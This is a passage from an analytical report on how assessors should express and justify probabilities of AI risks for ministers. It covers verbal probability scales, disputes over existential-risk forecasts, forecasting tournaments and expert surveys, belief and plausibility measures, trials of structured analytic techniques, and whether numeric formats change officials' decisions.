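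But word-only readers who looked at the scale again still did worse than readers who had numbers in the sentence. Mandel and Irwin showed some of the word-only readers a version of the NATO scale that ranked the phrases without percentages. These readers' best estimates were about as accurate as those of people who had seen the full version. On the measure that compared ranges, the percentages raised agreement only from 33% to 40%. So putting the numbers on a separate page did little to fix the meaning of the words, even for people who had just read that page.

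Practice may not be enough either. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had been trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases. When the context changed, the forecasters' interpretations varied as much as other people's. The British analysts studied by Ho and colleagues used probability words in their work, but their usage did not match their own organisation's scale.

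None of these experiments tested ministers who had used one scale for years. Such readers might do better than the public, but they would have to do much better for the printed scale to be as effective as a numerical range in the sentence, which works for people who have never seen the scale. New ministers arrive often, and assessments also reach legislators and foreign officials who may never have learned the scale.

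An official might ask an AI model what "unlikely" means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports earlier research which found that language models convert probability words into numbers much as people do, but that a model's existing beliefs about the statement distort the result. The official could therefore get a number that mixes the assessor's judgement with the model's own opinion of AI risk. The assessor can prevent this by stating the probability as a number.

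## Whether AI risks can be given a meaningful probability

Writing "5%" shows the minister which probability the assessor had in mind, but the assessor still needs some basis for it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has such a basis for existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean human extinction. They want governments to disregard these forecasts when making policy, but think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects could be useful.

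### Past cases, theory and judgement

If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for evidence when the estimate is about AI, because the probabilities they usually see come from an established method.

Most such methods estimate a probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

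A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

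The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can bet on a horse without knowing the tipster's reasons, but argue that a government must give reasons to anyone whose freedom it restricts. If it banned publishing AI models that anyone can download, the companies and researchers who use them could reasonably ask why. The exact number would matter a great deal, since even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development.

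The demand for reasons is fair, and a causal model can meet it better than a number alone because critics can dispute each step. But Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof only on people who want restrictions. A government that lets a company publish a dangerous model also exposes the public to a risk, and the public could just as reasonably ask for its reasons.

### How exaggeration escapes the scores

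The good record that a forecaster might offer governments instead of reasons is weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Both know all the true probabilities. F reports them. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high.

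F is the better forecaster, but F and G would each have to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those events G's caution worsens G's expected score by about 0.00003, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores far more than that. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a low probability to something that then happens, they would still need about a hundred million forecasts each.

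These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough on either score. An evaluator could also ignore the overall scores and count how often events happened after G gave them a 1% chance. If 1% were right, about 20 of 2,000 such events would happen, but in this example only about 10 would.

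An evaluator can detect that a forecaster exaggerates small risks by checking thousands of forecasts against outcomes, as an insurer might be able to do. Extinction could happen only once, and no one would be left to score the forecast. A forecaster's record on 2,000 other rare events would help in judging an extinction forecast only if the same skill applied to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen receives almost none. An unsure forecaster may therefore report the upper end of a range. But a forecaster can also reach a fairly high figure without exaggerating. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%, the average of the two.

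### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters and ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

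The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that looked like zero on the published graph.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events could not soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

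The choice of participants may have mattered too. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that in a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The answer format probably has less effect on experts who have already thought about the question, but nobody in that discussion knew how much less.

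Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

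Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk. It therefore doesn't follow that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger. Many of the questions were about energy or weapons, so this is a weak test of who understands AI. Still, it gives a minister no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

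### Newer panels

Later estimates look just as varied, largely because researchers have asked about different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. In that survey, "catastrophe" included any loss above $100 billion, whereas in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

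| Panel | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | same | 2100 | 12% |
| 2026 survey, experts, if AI progress is slow | same | 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 survey, experts, if AI progress is rapid | same | 2100 | 10% |
| 2026 survey, experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
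| Saeri and colleagues, experts | dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

A legislator could accurately quote either 2% or 62% as the experts' estimate of AI risk. Different definitions explain only some of the differences between estimates. The experts in the 2026 survey thought that if AI did cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives roughly 16% for an event of that size by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, even though their estimate was for a disaster with a far higher threshold for deaths, by an earlier date and from only one of the 24 kinds of risk.

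Part of the explanation may be that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. They describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. Their 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% indicates how precisely they measured the average opinion, but a minister could easily mistake it for a range for the risk itself.

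Even the organisers of a panel can misdescribe its forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post about the panel behind the 2026 survey, records a correction to an earlier report from the panel, which had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' average prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid.

The institute's comparison between slow and rapid progress is probably its most useful result for policy. The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. As with the two payment-system models, the ratio could be right even if the absolute figures are wrong, and it is more useful than those figures to a government that can influence the pace of AI development.

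### Replies in defence of numbers

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. The reply is strong because they can't compare the risk with and without restrictions unless they have some estimate of both.

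Numbers don't always make a view clearer, though. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. That is 40 times the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100. Because she gave a number, others can at least ask why she finds it reassuring.

Hickman also argues that people can make useful forecasts of events with no close precedent, and revise them as evidence arrives. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is only one success, and wars are much more common than extinctions, but a government following the forecast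 would have had time to prepare.

For AI, Hickman suggests asking how an earlier event would change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and a worried colleague at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the colleague sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand, and the colleague would raise it only to 10.2%.

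The sceptic's figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. The sceptic must either raise the total or lower the estimated chance of catastrophe after an attack. If the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible" and promised to be "more concerned" after an attack, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency.

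If the question about the attack has a deadline, evaluators can score the forecasts within a few years. The scores show who understands the earlier steps towards a catastrophe, but they don't test the final step, from a power cut to extinction. The tournament's results so far suggest that skill at predicting the earlier steps may not carry over to the final one.

Conditional forecasts can still help a government decide what to watch. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of virology problems. A government can find out whether AI has passed that test and prepare extra safeguards in advance, even though nobody can check the 1.5% estimate soon.

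A government that refuses to state a probability still assumes one when it decides, as Friedman and colleagues argued about high-stakes choices in general. Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this by choosing policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. A backup payment system might be one such policy, because it would also help in an ordinary power cut. But delaying a new AI model for a year would forgo large benefits if the model is safe, so a minister has to judge how likely it is to be dangerous.

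### Near-term risks with data

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply much less to computer intrusions. In the CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that intrusions are common enough for statistics and that analysts can trace how they happen. Attackers' motives and new methods remain uncertain, but assessors can start from past cases.

Forecasters can also learn fairly quickly whether they were right. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's future totals will show which forecasts were closer, although losses can rise for reasons other than AI and many victims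 never report them.

Rarer attacks are harder to forecast and to score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, come from an actor with links to a state, and cause disruption such as an outage of at least two hours. The forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

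That is a good score, but the 4% was the last estimate before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack. The "no" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer would have been the same if one of the 200 state-linked attacks that the NCSC counted in Britain had caused an outage with the help of AI, but investigators had not noticed or had not said so publicly.

The 10% estimate for the payment system falls between these cases, since only its first step has much data behind it. A minister given a single figure like this should ask which parts came from data.

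Another difficulty, raised by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) in *Dark Speculation*, is that an assessor can't give a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. This is a precedent for estimating costs but not probabilities, because insurers weren't asked how likely the bomb was. Writing detailed scenarios should still reduce the number of disasters that nobody has considered.

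### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks assessors should separate randomness from ignorance, which a single probability mixes together. For example, you might have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, but not know what is on the other three.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. You might say the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, which assumes that the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen. You could also reasonably give each unseen face an even chance of having a star, which makes the probability 5/12, or about 42%.

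Lohn's alternative measures, belief and plausibility, don't require a guess about the unseen faces. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. You know that one of the six faces has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. You know that two faces are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between the two measures, 3/6, is your ignorance.

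For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have experts divide 100% of their judgement between evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn writes these shares as three numbers in brackets. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn them into a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and divides the evidence in favour by all the evidence:

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

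An expert who gives a 25% probability of extinction by 2100 could mean very different things:

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, like someone who has seen every face of a die. If that is right, more research would be pointless, and the minister should decide now whether a one-in-four chance is acceptable.

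With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expert knows almost nothing, and the little evidence there is runs three to one against a catastrophe. The 25% could easily change. If new research raised the evidence in favour from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would rise to 40%. If the expert split the 0.996 evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead of setting it aside, the probability would be about 50% without any new research. The minister has good reason to pay for more evidence, and perhaps to take precautions that are easy to reverse while waiting for it.

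The method could also clarify why experts disagree. Lohn shows that a sceptic who gives a probability of 0.1% and a worried expert who gives 25% could both have a belief of 0.05%. They would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Asking the sceptic why they consider a catastrophe so unlikely would then be more useful than asking the two to debate the danger.

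### What the method costs a busy reader

A minister who receives belief and plausibility figures has to interpret at least two numbers instead of one, and both terms have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones. "99.7% plausible" sounds very likely, but in Lohn's sense it means only that there is almost no evidence against the claim. Lohn accepts that such figures could look alarming and lead to more aggressive policy. Even intelligence analysts confused confidence with probability in Irwin and Mandel's experiments, so a minister could well confuse plausibility with probability.

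The numbers may also not settle whether to pay for the $20 million safeguard, which the minister has to decide even if they describe the evidence accurately. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% fall on either side of the 1% threshold for paying, so the minister could argue for either choice.

Combining several experts' answers is harder still. Suppose one expert assigns a 15% belief to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest uncommitted, the combined belief is 32%, higher than either expert's own, because each has independent evidence of danger and neither has evidence against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, the combined belief in a catastrophe is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Neither rule is suitable if both experts read the same articles, because their evidence is then not independent. A minister can't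 check these choices without learning the mathematics.

Lohn's simpler recommendation avoids most of this. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the harm happening. An assessor could answer in one plain sentence: "We put the chance at 25%, but there is very little evidence either way, and a few new findings could change our estimate a lot."

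## Whether structured analysis improves the judgement

Research on whether structured analysis improves judgement is mostly discouraging for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), though more promising for Bayesian networks. In ACH, an assessor checks every piece of evidence against several explanations, which ought to produce better judgements than relying on instinct. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq, an American law made structured techniques of this kind compulsory for the intelligence agencies. A later US government handbook, published before this research, called ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

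### The battleship explosion

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 24 employees of a research company judged why a gun turret exploded on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Half of them had worked as intelligence analysts. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, or sabotage by the gun captain using a planted device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, and the later ones favoured friction. Twelve participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), and the rest used no set method. Lehner, one of the researchers, republished the experiment with colleagues in 2008.

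The study tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. It measured how strongly people's confidence in an explanation after one round correlated with how favourably they rated the next round's evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH seemed to help people with no experience of analysis, whose correlation was 0.19 with it and 0.77 without, but there were only twelve of them. ACH made no significant difference to the experienced analysts.

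ACH also didn't make people much more willing to change their minds. At the end, both groups still had the most confidence, on average, in the ramming explanation. The experiment can't show who was right, because nobody has conclusively established the cause.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues avoided that problem by inventing a question with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then used it, while the other chose its own approach.

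The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captive belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts also learned twelve facts about the captive and how common each one was in each tribe. For example, the captive was under 40, as were 10% of the smallest tribe and 90% of the largest. If the twelve facts are independent, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

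A further paper, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), covers the analysts' written notes from the same trial. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, and the table combines their results.

| Measure | Used ACH | Used no set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
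| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 whose notes allowed a check |

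The differences in error and in the totals could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it gives no sign that ACH made them more accurate either. Both groups did worse than if they had ignored all twelve facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population. That would have given an average error of 9.5 points, less than half that of either group.

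ACH has no step for considering such shares, which may explain why so few of its users considered them. An assessor of the payment system could make the same mistake by scoring dramatic reports about hackers without checking how often payment systems stop for a day. The assessor should start from the past record, even though AI may make it a poor guide, and explain the adjustment.

The ACH users were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but within that group, this skill was almost unrelated to accuracy. ACH's scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, may be part of the reason. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. ACH favours a rival hypothesis with almost no support, because only one piece of evidence contradicts it, and only mildly.

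Only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed that rule, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. So the trial measured ACH as analysts apply it after half a day's training, and analysts who apply it strictly might do better or worse.

Defenders of ACH could also object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, it is unlikely to help with a messy one. That doesn't quite follow, since a matrix may be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember. But ACH did not help the experienced analysts in the battleship exercise, which had 60 pieces of evidence and experts who disagreed.

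### Later trials of ACH

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that her 2019 results showed the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment used vaguer evidence than the tribes exercise. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Background checks described the suspects as "likely" or "highly likely" to be one or the other, and informants varied in reliability. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy, so they checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another and with how that person interpreted the probability words.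 The ACH users did no better than the others on any of these tests. They also tended to treat a 50% chance that a claim was true as evidence for the claim, even though it favoured neither side.

In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. When averaged, the judgements made before using ACH were more accurate. ACH users also tended to treat two facts that always occurred together as independent. An assessor of AI risk who did this might count a company's test result twice, once from the company's report and again from a newspaper article about it.

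Many analysts may also not have the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to correct. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24. Half the students had learned about ACH and half about bias in general. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found no confirmation bias in most of 62 Dutch military analysts.

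In one experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university tried different layouts of the matrix used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The standard layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, did not reduce confirmation bias. Swapping the rows and columns did, perhaps because people could then read all the evidence about one hypothesis in a single line. An agency that uses these matrices could easily make that change, although the result needs repeating with analysts.

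The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may harm it, and it advises agencies against making ACH or training in it compulsory. Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the experiments, so he was partly judging his own work. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately from him and found no clear benefit either.

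### Bayesian networks built by groups

The evidence for Bayesian networks is better. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for building one as a group. Each member first draws a diagram of causes and effects alone, then sees the others' diagrams and can revise their own. Once the group has agreed on a network and its probabilities, software does the calculations. The US government funded the work as part of a search for better ways to analyse intelligence.

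*Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process* describes a test of the revision stage. People with a little training drew diagrams for two problems, rated six diagrams by others, and then changed their own if they wished. The revised diagrams were better. In a separate experiment, individuals who built networks with BARD scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than a control group on reasoning accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average BARD user would score higher than about 79% of people without it.

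The project's main trial compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 individuals using ordinary office software. It involved 256 people and three problems over five weeks. The teams did better by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. However, team members could work together as well as use networks, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the networks. BARD's developers ran the trials and wrote the problems.

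The problems in these trials contained the information needed to work out the correct answers. Software is bound to help with this, because computers combine probabilities better than people do in their heads. An assessor of the payment system has a harder task, because nobody supplies the chance that attackers can disable the backup. The trials are good evidence that a network helps people draw the right conclusion from probabilities they already have, but they don't establish that drawing a network helps people estimate the probabilities.

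### When a story seems likelier than its parts

Setting out causes can make a judgement worse if the assessor doesn't then calculate the probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

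This can't be right, because whenever both events happen, a suspension happens. The longer forecast probably seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. Each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and it is an obvious danger for anyone who presents AI risk as a scenario. A minister may think a payment stoppage is more likely after reading the four steps that lead to it than after reading about the stoppage alone.

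Multiplying the probabilities of the steps prevents this. Suppose a forecaster in 1982 had put the chance of an invasion at 2%, and the chance of a suspension after an invasion at 20%. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Since no probability is greater than 100%, the product can never be higher than the chance of any step in it. To get the total chance of a suspension, the forecaster would add the chance of one without an invasion. If that is 0.3%, the total is 0.7%. Because the total includes the 0.4%, the forecaster can't rate the detailed story as more likely than the event it leads to.

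Adding up the probabilities of different routes to a harm can overstate the total, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In an experiment that Mandel and colleagues cite, students forecast terrorism either as a whole or separately for attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by others. The separate estimates added up to an average of 2.4 times the estimate for the whole. The analysts in the tribes exercise made the same kind of error when their four probabilities added up to 154% or more. When they judged only whether the captive came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100%.

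An assessor who lists eight pathways to an AI catastrophe and estimates the probability of each could therefore exaggerate the total, even if the list is incomplete. Estimating the total separately is a useful check. If the eight estimates add up to 12% but the assessor would have put the total at 5%, one of the figures needs to change, and deciding which may reveal a pathway that the assessor overlooked or counted twice.

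### Overconfidence in every step

The result of multiplying probabilities is only as accurate as the probabilities themselves, and officials tend to make those too extreme. In Friedman's study of 63,130 judgements by national security officials, things they judged 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

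These errors grow when an assessor multiplies probabilities. Four steps at 90% each give a 66% chance that all four happen, but if the true chance of each is 57%, the result is only about 11%. Multiplying can also make a risk look too small. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Four steps at 10% each give one in 10,000, while four at 32% give about one in 100. An assessor who is overconfident that each step will fail could therefore underestimate the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of about 100. Friedman's figures come from survey questions rather than steps in a causal model, so they illustrate the danger but do not provide a correction to apply.

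The officials were also biased towards false positives, meaning that they were too ready to believe false statements. To check that the wording of the questions wasn't responsible, Friedman gave random halves of the officials opposite versions. For example, one half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 questions the sum averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

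The bias also appeared when officials used probability words. Statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, but those they called "almost certain" were false almost three times as often. Officials were more overconfident and more prone to false positives in forecasts than in judgements about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If so, asking "Will AI-enabled attackers stop the payment system?" raises the probability analysts give. Friedman recommends that analysts always spread their probability across several possibilities. This is a good argument for considering competing hypotheses, even though ACH has done poorly in trials. But the analysts who considered four tribes still gave probabilities that added up to far more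 than 100%, so someone has to check the total.

Officials who spent two minutes reading about this overconfidence improved mainly by becoming more cautious. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

A finished assessment might correct these intuitions, but Friedman argues they still matter because first impressions influence later analysis, and because ministers and generals often decide without any structured process.

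### Averaging and training

The most effective remedy in the tribes exercise was to adjust and average the analysts' answers, which required no training for the analysts. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61% below the original.

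Much of that gain came from avoiding extreme answers rather than pooling knowledge. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, and averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. But the analysts' average was more accurate than an even split, and it put the tribes closer to the right order as the group grew. Averaging more random numbers did not improve the order. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three people. A government could feasibly have three assessors estimate the same steps separately, though averaging won't remove a mistake that all three share.

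Longer training can also help. *Developing expert political judgment (2016)* reports that, in four years of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. These tournaments are better evidence about forecasting than a puzzle with invented tribes because they used real political events.

### A judgement that others can check

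Apart from any gain in accuracy, setting out an analysis lets a reader challenge a single step of it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method particularly for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement.

The trials provide some indirect evidence of this benefit. Dhami and colleagues could see from the analysts' notes that 22 of the 25 ACH users had ignored the tribes' sizes. A supervisor with the same notes could have sent the work back. If the analysts had reported only "46%" or "likely", nobody could have known whether they had calculated the answer properly or made a lucky guess.

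But the notes also show that an audit trail can mislead. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so an official who inspected one of those matrices would have been checking reasoning that did not produce the judgement. The researchers who found these faults knew the right answer and had time to code every page. None of these trials tested whether a minister given a matrix or a network would notice a mistake in it.

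The evidence therefore supports asking for a causal model mainly because others can inspect and challenge it. Structured analysis could plausibly improve accuracy where software combines known probabilities, but ACH has not been shown to do so. To make inspection worthwhile, a minister could ask assessors to report their final probability next to the product of the probabilities for each step, and to explain any gap. If the steps multiply to 2% and the assessor reports 10%, the other 8 percentage points should come from routes the assessor can name, or from an explicit allowance for routes nobody has thought of.

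## Whether the format changes what officials choose

A minister may understand an assessment perfectly and still make the same choice they would have made from a single probability word. In August 2015, Friedman and colleagues tested whether the format affects officials' choices by randomly giving them the same facts in words or in numbers (*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). Their 407 participants were mostly American military officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

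### Words and numbers in a hostage rescue

In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a particular compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Others read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. The text also gave the chances that the raid would hurt soldiers or civilians. The officials then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

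Among 199 officials at Air University, those who saw numbers supported the raid less than those who saw words (an average of 4.52 against 5.33) and supported waiting more (4.11 against 3.14). Since 4 is the middle of the scale, both groups on average favoured the raid, but only the group with words was against waiting. If numbers gave officials a false sense of precision, those who saw them should have acted too readily, given the estimate too much weight and seen little reason to wait, but the results contradicted all three predictions.

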